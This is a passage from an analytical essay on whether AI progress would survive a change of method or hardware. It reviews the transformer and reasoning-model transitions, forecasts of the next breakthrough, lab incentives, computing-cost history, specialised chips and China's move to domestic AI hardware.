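They might if the gains are recent enough. On the same assumption, research effort would have risen by about 40% when staff went from six times as productive to 12 times. That would pass the threshold if the new models were at most about two points better than the old ones, but not if they were five points better. Anthropic could settle this by publishing its internal models' scores and a proper measurement of how much the models help. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

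OpenAI and Google have published figures on AI's performance in real work. Naam calculates from them that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are more than 30 times as long. An assistant that reliably does 16-minute jobs can still help researchers a lot, particularly if they run dozens at once, but somebody has to divide up the work and decide what is worth trying.

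If LLMs stopped improving, developers would keep the help they already had from AI research assistants, but that help would stop growing. Cotra points out that it has to keep growing just to maintain the faster rate of progress. The assistants could therefore delay when present methods stop producing improvements, and would speed up the early months of a search for new methods. They would be least useful if the new methods depended on judgement that present methods had failed to produce.

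## What happens when one AI method gives way to another

The leading way of building language models has changed twice in the past ten years, and neither change brought a long stall. The transformer replaced the LSTM after 2017, and from 2024 developers added long rounds of reinforcement learning to pretraining. These are the best recent tests of whether progress survives a change of method, though they are fairly easy ones because both changes stayed within deep learning.

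### From the LSTM to the transformer

An LSTM reads in sequence, so it can't process the tenth word until it has processed the ninth. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which makes much fuller use of GPUs. Transformers are based on the attention mechanism, which researchers added in 2014 to translation networks that also read in sequence. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, showed that attention worked better without the sequential part. They trained their largest model in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

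LSTMs were still improving, and Google had started moving its translation service to them only the year before. The change shows that a better method can replace one that is still improving, but it is little evidence of how quickly researchers can replace one that has stopped.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small LSTMs and transformers and compared the compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. At an error of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and at a lower error of 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. They estimated that the gap was about 77 times at the scale of 2017 models.

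The gap grows because the transformer's error falls faster as compute rises. Suppose the LSTM's reducible error is proportional to 1/C^p and the transformer's to 1/C^q, with q larger than p. A transformer can then match an LSTM trained with compute C by using an amount proportional to C^(p/q), so

saving from switching ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

If p were 0.07 and q were 0.10 (round numbers for illustration), the exponent would be 0.3, and the saving would double with every tenfold increase in compute.

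Gundlach and colleagues also removed four refinements that developers had made to the transformer since 2017, which hardly changed how fast the error fell with compute. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they attribute 72% (on a logarithmic scale) of the efficiency gains they could account for since 2012 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. On this account, algorithms improve in small steps for long periods, with rare jumps.

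The extrapolation is long, since the largest model tested had only 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the ones tested.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller effect. It fitted a scaling law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. The transformer improved performance as much as using about 7.2 times the compute would have (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), which equals nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The paper also tested whether the rate of progress had changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The rates before and after differed markedly for 2017 but only slightly for the other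 years, so the paper reported no strong evidence of a drastic speedup. The data were too noisy to rule out a weaker one.

The two estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues assumed that the transformer reduces error by the same proportion at every scale. Under that assumption, its advantage barely grows, from 6.6 times at 10^22 operations to 7.2 times at 10^25. If they are right, the transformer was one big step among many, and extending the earlier trend would have given a reasonably good forecast. But if most of the decade's gains came from one discovery, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, extending the trend means assuming there will be another such discovery.

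The choice of baseline can also make progress look steadier than it is. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of modern transformer with more compute each year. Nobody has invented anything new, so its efficiency doesn't improve relative to an ordinary transformer, but it appears to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is also sceptical of exponential efficiency gains. He thinks there will always be work to do in adapting models to new hardware or a new scale, but that the gains are capped each time.

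### From pretraining to reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the older GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match models of this kind on mathematics and science tests, with a range of 1 to 100 times. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute. In Anthropic's models, about half the benefit came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer.

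A tenfold gain is about as large as the one Ho and colleagues estimate for the transformer. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 130 for the best model three months earlier. Epoch AI reports that the best reasoning models have since gained 14 points a year, while models without reasoning training have gained 6.

It is less clear that reasoning caused the faster growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. That date is approximate, because the scores have error margins of several points. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up in October 2024, which fits the release better.

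The scores of models without reasoning training raise a bigger doubt. Their best score rose by only about 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year, ending with GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year combines a flat year with a fast one, and 14 points a year isn't much faster than 11. Some of the later gains may have come from reasoning models through distillation, as in DeepSeek's V3. Still, something else was probably speeding up progress in 2024.

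Epoch AI warns that several changes came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of RL and more compute at run time. Its fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL training hasn't focused on. Only about a year of data came from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

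The index's scale is another source of doubt. According to *General capability*, the distance between two ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, much as with IQ, so a point gained in 2026 may not represent the same improvement as one gained in 2023.

AI coding tools cannot explain the early part of the acceleration. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst notes that it began at least 18 months before these tools were much help to researchers. Like Ord, he suspects that the faster pace is temporary, because RL started from such a low base.

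Reasoning training almost certainly produced a one-off jump, and it probably explains much of the faster progress in mathematics and programming. It is also good evidence that a new method can spread quickly. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher than o1-preview. Google released a reasoning model the next day, and Anthropic followed in late February. All three releases came within six months of o1-preview.

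### A forecast that progress would level off

In March 2025, while the acceleration was under way, Thane Ruthenis published a pessimistic forecast on LessWrong. He argued that no known way of improving LLMs would lead to AGI. He expected pretraining to keep bringing gains, but gains less and less related to general intelligence. RL would produce reliable tools for particular kinds of work, but these tools would fail outside the settings they were trained in. He thought AGI would need a few new insights and was perhaps 5 to 15 years away.

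Ruthenis's main reason was that models lose track of long tasks. A person who spends a month on a project builds up an understanding that no training text contains. He expected each increase in RL to only slightly extend the length of task models could handle, at steeply rising cost, without teaching them a method that works for tasks of any length.

The first part of that prediction looks wrong. METR's longest time horizon was about one hour when he wrote. By April 2026 it was roughly 17 hours, according to the website Globaia, though measurements that long are noisy. He could still be right about the cost, which rose as models reasoned for longer. The ECI hasn't levelled off either, but he expected scores on checkable problems to keep rising, so the index is a weak test of his view.

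His forecast of how widely the gains would spread was more accurate. Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in mathematics and programming, and that reasoning hardly helped on two tests, one of creative writing and one of guessing where a photo was taken. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR also fits his forecast. But only about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no gain, and three early reasoning models beat the much larger GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers.

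Ruthenis expected the evidence to have nearly eliminated rival views by the end of 2025, but it had not. His forecast still holds up better for open-ended research than for programming. A model that could choose and finish a worthwhile research project lasting months, in a field where no computer can check the answer, would be strong evidence against the forecast.

### Alexander's estimate of the next wait

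If Ruthenis is right, progress depends on when the next big idea arrives. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander estimates the wait from the time since the last one. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he puts the median wait for an equally important advance at nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. He calls this Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on.

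The numbers follow from one assumption. Suppose the whole gap between two great advances lasts D years, and today is equally likely to fall anywhere in it. If t years have already passed, t/D is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than y years only if D is greater than t + y, which means that t/D is less than t/(t + y). So

P(wait longer than y) = t/(t + y)

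With t at 9, the formula gives a median wait of nine years for an advance and a 25% chance of one within three years. It also gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years, so it is less reassuring than it looks from the median alone.

The result depends heavily on which past advance counts as comparable:

| Last comparable advance | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance of another within | Even chance within |
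|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | about 20 years | 59 years |

Critics who think AI needs only one more change as big as the shift to reasoning models have good reason to expect it soon, but those who think neural networks were a mistake should expect to wait a very long time for a replacement.

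The 43-year gap in Alexander's own list offers a test of his formula. In 1976, nine years into the gap, the formula would have implied an even chance of a breakthrough by 1985. The next breakthrough on his list came in 2010. The formula implied a 21% chance (9/43) that the gap would last that long, so the gap doesn't refute it. But the list omits backpropagation in 1986 and the LSTM in 1997, which would split the gap into shorter ones, so the result depends heavily on which milestones someone picks after the fact.

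Another approach is to assume that breakthroughs arrive at a constant average rate. If they come every m years on average, the chance of at least one within y years is

1 − e^(−y/m)

If only deep learning and the transformer count as advances, there have been two in the 59 years since 1967, which implies about a 10% chance of another within three years and a median wait of 20 years. If the count starts in 2010 and includes the transformer, chatbots trained on human feedback and reasoning models, there have been three in 16 years. The chance of another within three years then rises to 43%, and the median wait falls to less than four years. Alexander's estimate of 25% falls between these two figures, but they are too far apart for it to be much of a forecast.

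He thinks his estimate errs on the slow side because the number of researchers is growing. Measuring waits in years of research effort instead of calendar years adjusts the formula for this growth. If effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and continues to do so, the median wait drops from nine years to 2.7. This assumes the next big idea takes no more effort to find than the last one, which evidence from chips and drugs makes doubtful.

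### Whether laboratories could switch within months

A new method takes time to develop even after it is found. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, though Alexander thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, which developers wouldn't have to do again. His estimate of a "few months of confusion" also depends on laboratories being able to quickly pick the right candidate from those they already have.

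Existing data centres would certainly help companies test new methods. Training ten candidates at a tenth of full scale takes about as much compute as one full run, so a large company could do it in a few months. The quick spread of reasoning models also supports his argument, but DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic were following a method that OpenAI had already shown to work, which is easier than choosing among untested ideas.

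A small trial may not identify the right method. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage was much smaller at low compute. They point out that a method could even do worse than current ones in small experiments and better at full scale. A company that keeps only the methods that do best in small trials might discard such a method.

A new method also needs its own recipe for scaling up. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to put most extra compute into bigger models, with a much smaller increase in training text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that model size and training text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the better recipe was equivalent to using about 3.7 times the compute at 2023 scale. Developers took two years to find it, even though they were already using the architecture heavily.

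Several alternative architectures, such as Mamba and a modernised LSTM called xLSTM, roughly match the transformer in published comparisons without clearly beating it. Developers could adopt them quickly, but they would probably run into the same limits if those limits came from the training data or from learning by predicting text. More radical proposals might avoid those limits, but they are further from working. A transition of a few months seems plausible if the successor is a modest change already tried at medium scale. A few years is a safer guess for the kind of replacement that LeCun or Marcus has in mind.

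### Why the field might stay with LLMs

The success of LLMs may also have reduced the number of candidates to replace them. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI test of abstract puzzles, said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He argued that the company had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that excitement about LLMs had drawn attention and effort away from everything else. Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and he thinks LLMs rely too much on patterns they have already seen. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains a few examples.

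His estimate of the delay is a guess about what would have happened otherwise. There is better evidence that research became more concentrated. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, analysed the topics of AI preprints and found that their variety had stopped growing. It also found that research involving companies was less varied than university research but more influential. Company researchers favoured deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing over other approaches.

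The study predates ChatGPT, and the field has probably become more concentrated since. But the study can't show that the neglected ideas would have worked. Researchers may have moved to deep learning because it was better, and the results since 2020 suggest that many of them chose well. Chips designed for current methods also make alternatives harder to try.

A leading company also takes a financial risk when it changes course. Suppose another generation of LLMs has a 90% chance of earning $10 billion, while the same money spent on an untried method has a 10% chance of earning $50 billion. On average, the LLMs earn $9 billion and the new method $5 billion, so the company stays with LLMs. If progress on LLMs slows and their chance of success falls to 30%, they earn $3 billion on average and switching looks better. Alexander expects companies to behave roughly this way.

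But competitors took less than six months to copy reasoning models. If quick copying cuts the prize for a new method from $50 billion to $20 billion, the average return on searching for one is only $2 billion, and the company should keep making disappointing LLMs. Every company in the industry could then be waiting for another to pay for the search.

Lock-in hasn't stopped large changes within the LLM approach. Six months after Chollet's complaint, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on his ARC-AGI test, up from GPT-4o's 5%, and he called it a genuine breakthrough. OpenAI had taken a risk on a new training method while models trained with the old one were still selling. It could do so cheaply because o3 used the same architecture and chips as OpenAI's other models.

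### The money behind alternatives

Some investors are funding bigger changes of method. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised its reported $1 billion to build world models. LeCun thinks predicting the next word teaches a system too little about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large LLM. A critic could answer that most of what a child sees is repetitive, and that children born blind also become intelligent.

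LeCun's design learns a compressed description of a scene and predicts how that description will change. Predicting every pixel of a video would be hopeless, since nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move. At Meta in 2025, his colleagues trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots using it could pick up and move unfamiliar objects in new places 65% to 80% of the time. This is a real result in robotics, but V-JEPA 2 is far from replacing a model that writes software.

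Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion that September and a further $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. It had no product and had said almost nothing about its methods. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that the field was returning to an "age of research" after several years in which scaling had crowded out new ideas. Epoch AI's index, which covers models from most leading developers up to the summer of 2026, includes none from his company or LeCun's. Neither company was trying to sell a chatbot, so their absence doesn't show that they have failed.

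Together the two companies have raised about $4 billion, as much as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spend on data centres and other assets in two days at their 2026 rate. Whether that is enough depends on how much it costs to discover a new method. The transformer's inventors needed only a handful of GPUs to show that it worked, and a billion dollars can pay for many experiments of that size. It wouldn't pay for a full-scale competitor to the best LLMs, so developing a promising result would still require a large company or a new round of investment.

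Investors seem willing to back proven researchers before they have anything to sell, and this is some of the best evidence for the persistence claim. But much of the investors' wealth comes from the AI boom, and they might be less generous if LLMs disappointed them.

### A breakthrough that markets don't see coming

Steven Byrnes doubts that the search will need much money. He expects the first real AGI to use a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a fairly uniform structure, and people use the same basic design to farm, do mathematics and build rockets. The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in the human genome. He takes these facts as evidence that a relatively simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists, even though neuroscientists haven't worked out what it is.

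Byrnes thinks this algorithm could train an AI as capable as a person on hardware about as powerful as one gaming computer. Most of the work would go into making it useful at all. Until then, it would look worse than an LLM at everything people pay for, so it would make no money and attract little attention. He guesses that going from there to far beyond human ability might take no more than about 30 person-years of research and two calendar years.

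If he is right, revenue and investment are of little use in predicting when the breakthrough will come. A small group working on toy problems could find the algorithm during a boom or a crash, and investors would see almost no sign of it beforehand. Progress would then be more likely to recover eventually than the financial evidence suggests, because the search could survive bankruptcies. But demand would have little to do with the timing, so OpenAI's sales would not be evidence of a short wait.

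Byrnes argues that something so valuable could still be undiscovered, because simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time even when they are worth a lot, as wheels on suitcases did. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem with a $1 million prize, which has remained unsolved for more than 150 years. These examples show that a long delay is possible, but they don't make a sudden discovery likely.

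His hardware estimate is also very optimistic. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 3,000 top gaming graphics cards. To fit on one machine, the algorithm would have to do without nearly all of that detail.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that a weak version of a new method would probably come first. People could combine it with LLMs, and it would gradually become useful as they worked out how to improve it. He also expects the first version of any major capability to need a lot of compute, and later versions to need less. He put the chance that LLMs will be the main route to AGI at about 65%, assuming AGI arrives before 2035.

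The two past changes fit Greenblatt's account better than Byrnes's. Researchers added attention to older networks before it replaced them, and they were prompting models to reason step by step two years before o1. The transformer began as a small, cheap experiment, as Byrnes would expect, but turning it into ChatGPT took years of scaling and a lot of money. If the next method develops the same way, customers and investors will see early versions and can pay to improve them. Byrnes could fairly object that both changes produced better systems for learning from human text, and that his proposed algorithm would learn differently.

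## What happens when one kind of hardware gives way to another

Neither of the recent changes in AI method required a new kind of machine. Computing hardware has changed more deeply, and several times, yet computing kept getting cheaper, which is probably the strongest historical evidence for the persistence claim.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the case famous. In an article for the website Edge, he described Moore's law as the fifth paradigm of exponential growth in computing. The first four were electromechanical parts, relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes), vacuum tubes and separate transistors. The fifth is the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. Kurzweil's chart of 49 famous computers shows computing power rising exponentially from the punched-card equipment of the 1890 American census. He thinks the pressure to find a new paradigm grows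 as the current one runs out.

### How smooth the curve is

The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, with hand arithmetic as the starting point. He found that a calculation cost about seven trillion times less in 2006 than in 1850. His estimates for each decade after the Second World War imply these doubling times:

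| Period | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

Progress was fast in every decade, though the rate varied more than threefold. Nordhaus couldn't explain why it slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

Nordhaus found a sharp break in the trend at about 1944. Before then, computing improved by about 3% a year, no faster than the rest of the economy. Kurzweil's first two paradigms fall mostly before the break, so the period of fast improvement that followed contains only two changes of device, from tubes to transistors and from separate transistors to integrated circuits.

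The slow period is also a problem for the view that demand drives progress. Manufacturers made about 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. Yet a calculation on a typical machine of 1900 to 1939 cost only about 37% less than on a late nineteenth-century one. Nordhaus measured these early machines mainly by how fast they could add, so he may have missed improvements in reliability and ease of use. Still, sales grew more than a hundredfold without leading to improvement at anything like the pace of Moore's law.

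Computing changed in the 1940s partly because armies wanted to calculate artillery tables and break codes. But the vacuum tube was already available because of radio. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, later developed the transistor largely for telephone equipment. Both devices came from industries with their own reasons to pay for them. They also arrived early. In Nordhaus's data, the first transistor computers date from 1956, five years before the last tube machines. So computer makers never had to wait for a successor after the old device had failed.

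The size of the improvement depends on the measure. Between 1969 and 2004, the US government's price index for computers fell by 23% a year after inflation, while Nordhaus's measure of the price of computing power fell by about 51% (both are logarithmic rates). Over 35 years, that is a fall of about 3,000 times on the first measure and about 50 million times on the second. Much of the gap is because the government prices whole computers, including parts such as disk drives and cases that don't follow Moore's law. In late 2005, the processor in one Dell desktop cost $218 of the $809 total.

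Nordhaus also had to join several measures together, from the speed of addition to modern benchmarks. He checked the resulting index by timing additions and multiplications on a recent computer, and the two agreed to within about 15%. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes another series with a tenfold gain every five years since 1940, close to his long-run rate, although the two series share some data. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* reports that figures from an earlier version of his work differ from those in other sources by orders of magnitude.

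Kurzweil's choice of machines for his chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, is a less serious source of bias than his choice of computing as the example. His sources are largely computer-history timelines, which favour successful machines. That is reasonable for a chart of the best computing available, but it hides failures such as the superconducting computer that IBM abandoned in 1983.

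### When processors stopped getting faster

Computing also provides a counterexample. For about 30 years, shrinking a transistor also let it switch faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A transistor's power use follows roughly

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

If engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller, its capacitance and voltage fall by the same factor, and the clock can run 1.4 times faster. Each transistor then uses half the power, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip gives off as much heat as before.

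Around 2005 this stopped working, because engineers could no longer lower the voltage without transistors leaking too much current when they were supposed to be off. If voltage stays the same in the example, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the chip gives off twice the heat. Chipmakers could still add transistors but couldn't keep speeding them up.

Intel's first microprocessor ran at 740,000 cycles a second in 1971, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in 2004, about 5,000 times faster. Clock speeds then stalled. Twenty years later the fastest desktop chips ran at a little over 6 billion cycles a second, and only in bursts. John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote the standard textbook on computer design, estimate that the speed of a single processor rose 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011, 12% until 2015 and about 3.5% after that.

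It happened despite enormous demand. Smartphones and cloud computing were both growing quickly, almost every customer wanted a faster processor, and Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories in about a decade.

Chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only when a program can divide its work. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on n processors, then

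speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 95% of a program's work can be split among processors, 64 processors make it about 15 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster. If only half can be split, the program can become at most twice as fast. Graphics and neural networks gained a great deal from parallel chips, while programs in which each step depends on the last gained very little.

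Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly when new kinds of chip and cloud computing were included. They date the slowdown in this decline to the mid-2010s, about ten years after processor speeds levelled off.

Demand kept computing improving but could not determine which aspects improved. After 2004, computing kept getting cheaper, but existing programs did not keep speeding up on their own. AI could likewise make rapid progress on work that suits the available methods and little on the rest.

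### The hardware lottery

Neural networks were lucky in this change. They are the main example in *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), which uses its title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of weights. With 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this takes about 17 million multiplications, and the computer can calculate each output independently of the others. An ordinary processor performs a few complicated operations at a time and waits for data to travel to and from memory. A GPU runs at a lower clock speed but does around 100 times as many calculations at once, because its designers built it to colour millions of pixels on a screen. The specialised AI machines of the 1980s did not help with neural networks, since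 most were suited to logic programs.

Hooker notes that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

The timing also mattered, because ordinary processors were improving more slowly than before. In 2017 Nvidia estimated that a GPU trained a well-known image network at least 35 times as fast as an ordinary processor. When the performance per dollar of ordinary processors was rising by 48% a year, the same gain would have taken about nine years, but at the 8% a year of 2008 to 2013 it would have taken about 46. Researchers could have spent more on ordinary processors instead, as Google did, but few laboratories could match its 16,000 cores.

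People who wanted better video games paid for the GPU's development. AI customers contributed very little to it, much as early computer buyers contributed little to the development of the vacuum tube.

Hooker's evidence about ideas that lost is weaker. She cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. Two Google engineers reported in 2019 that these ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and Google's own chips. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on better hardware, and Hooker admits that such questions are hard to answer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips tuned for transformers could hold back text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it. That seems a poor example, since at least one company has made text diffusion very fast on ordinary Nvidia GPUs.

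Algorithms also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can write algorithms for hardware that is not yet common and so create a market for it. Nvidia added circuits for neural networks to its GPUs once enough customers were training them. But chipmakers respond to demand that already exists. Hooker notes that a chip pays off only if it stays in use for more than about three years, so designers mostly optimise for proven models.

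### The fast lane and the slow lane

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, who study the economics of computing, think specialised chips will make progress more uneven. For decades everyone bought similar processors, so the money spent on office computers also paid for better scientific computing. When those general processors start improving more slowly, the largest users switch to specialised chips, which leaves less money to improve the general ones. General processors then improve even more slowly, and more users switch.

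They estimated how many specialised chips a buyer would need to justify the cost of designing one:

| Advantage of the specialised chip | General processors improve 48% a year | General processors improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| Twice as fast | about 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

AI developers easily pass these thresholds. The people left on slower general-purpose chips include those whose calculations don't suit specialised chips, whose markets are small, or whose methods change too quickly for anyone to design a chip around them. New AI methods often have small markets and change this quickly.

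The disadvantage of a method that runs only on general processors grows with time. If computing per dollar rises 30% a year on AI chips and 8% a year on general processors, that disadvantage grows about sixfold in ten years.

Unsuitable hardware would not hold back a proven method for long, because large companies can now afford to develop almost any chip. Hooker estimated that developing one costs $30 million to $80 million. Even ten times the upper figure is less than half a percent of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested in the third quarter of 2026. But she also estimated that development takes two to three years, and more money shortens that only a little. If the successor to LLMs needs different chips, the pause in progress would therefore probably last longer than a few months.

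### Google's and Amazon's chips

Substitution is much easier when the new chip does the same kind of arithmetic. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) has a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, which reduces how often the chip must access memory. The design gives up some of a GPU's flexibility for efficiency at large matrix multiplications. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and a full system of the generation it introduced in 2025 links 9,216 chips. Nvidia's main system that year linked 72 GPUs as tightly in one rack, though customers join many racks into larger clusters.

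Amazon rents out computing on its own Trainium chips and competes mainly on price. In October 2025 it opened a cluster of nearly 500,000 of them for Anthropic, which also agreed that month to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so a leading developer doesn't have to depend on one supplier's design.

It does have to maintain software for all three. Much of Nvidia's advantage lies in CUDA, the programming system it introduced in 2007, and in the many fast routines people have written for it. In September 2025 Anthropic explained that Claude had given worse answers for several weeks, partly because a fault in the compiler for Google's chips sometimes excluded the most probable next word. Few small companies could find and fix such a problem.

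Custom chips also leave the main manufacturing constraints in place, because they too depend on TSMC and on the same scarce memory.

### Light, analogue memory and artificial neurons

More unusual devices could save far more energy in principle, but their results so far are small.

Optical chips multiply by passing light through components that dim or combine it. In April 2025 the American company Lightmatter described an optical processor in *Nature* that ran standard image and language networks almost as accurately as ordinary chips. It performed about 65 trillion operations a second on roughly 80 watts, fewer per watt than Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, though the number formats aren't quite comparable. An optical processor still needs electronics to store numbers and convert them to and from light. Data centres already use light on a huge scale to carry data between chips.

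Analogue chips store each weight as an electrical property of a memory cell. Applying voltages to the cells multiplies the inputs by the weights and adds up the results in place, so the weights don't have to move. In 2023 IBM ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights across five such chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, more than 60,000 times as many. Analogue values also drift and contain noise. A trained network can tolerate some of this, but training depends on adding up very small adjustments accurately.

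Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips save energy by working only when an artificial neuron fires. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, has 1.15 billion of these neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts. Developers can't simply transfer an LLM to it, because the usual training method doesn't apply directly to neurons that either fire or don't. IBM's NorthPole, which is only partly modeled on the brain, keeps the weights next to the processors. It has run a small language model very efficiently, but each chip holds only 224 megabytes, so a model with 500 gigabytes of weights would need more than 2,000 chips.

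No leading developer is known to have trained a frontier model on any of these devices. Doing so would require new compilers and number formats, and in some cases new training methods and manufacturing processes. Hooker cites lead times of 10 to 20 years for hardware made of new materials, and considers funding the main obstacle when no commercial use is in sight.

Conventional chips keep improving while their successors are being developed. Suppose a new device offers ten times as much computing per dollar as today's chips but takes eight years to reach the market. If conventional chips improve by a factor of 1.3 each year, they will be about eight times better by then, and the new device's advantage will have shrunk to about 20%. If conventional chips stop improving, the new device keeps its tenfold advantage. This supports the idea that a stall makes successors more attractive, but somebody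 has to start paying for them years before the stall.

### China's forced substitution

Export controls have created something close to a natural experiment. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, whether or not Chinese companies had good replacements. Demand for AI stayed strong while the preferred hardware became hard to buy.

The experiment isn't clean, because Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, as The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei* reports. China's government also pushed them to switch. TRT World's *Huawei unveils new tech for AI as US imposes curbs* reports that, according to unnamed sources who spoke to the Financial Times in September 2025, the internet regulator had ordered technology companies to cancel purchases of one Nvidia chip. The restrictions tightened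 again in November 2026, when Nvidia stopped shipping its H200 chip to China a day after a new American rule on remote access, according to VietTimes' *Trung Quốc huấn luyện mô hình AI 285 tỷ tham số*.

Running models on domestic chips came before training on them. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which it had adapted for Huawei's Ascend chips, but The Standard's *China's AI darling DeepSeek previews new model adapted for Huawei chip technology* (2026) notes that the company didn't disclose which chips it had used to train the model. Two people in the semiconductor industry told The Business Times that DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia chips.

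Training has been harder. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June that Chinese chipmakers were struggling with it. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes a claim by the Shenzhen government that a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend chips had post-trained a DeepSeek model, but pretraining is more demanding. In September, analysts told the Associated Press that training in China still often relied on American chips (*Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, Associated Press, 2026).

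The best-documented pretraining on Chinese chips comes from China Telecom, a state-owned phone company. In January it released TeleChat3, a series of models trained on 15 trillion tokens with Huawei chips, the largest of which has 105 billion parameters (weights). RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) notes that the company gave no figures for efficiency or failure rates. In November, China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) described a larger model, pretrained on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, that has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token.

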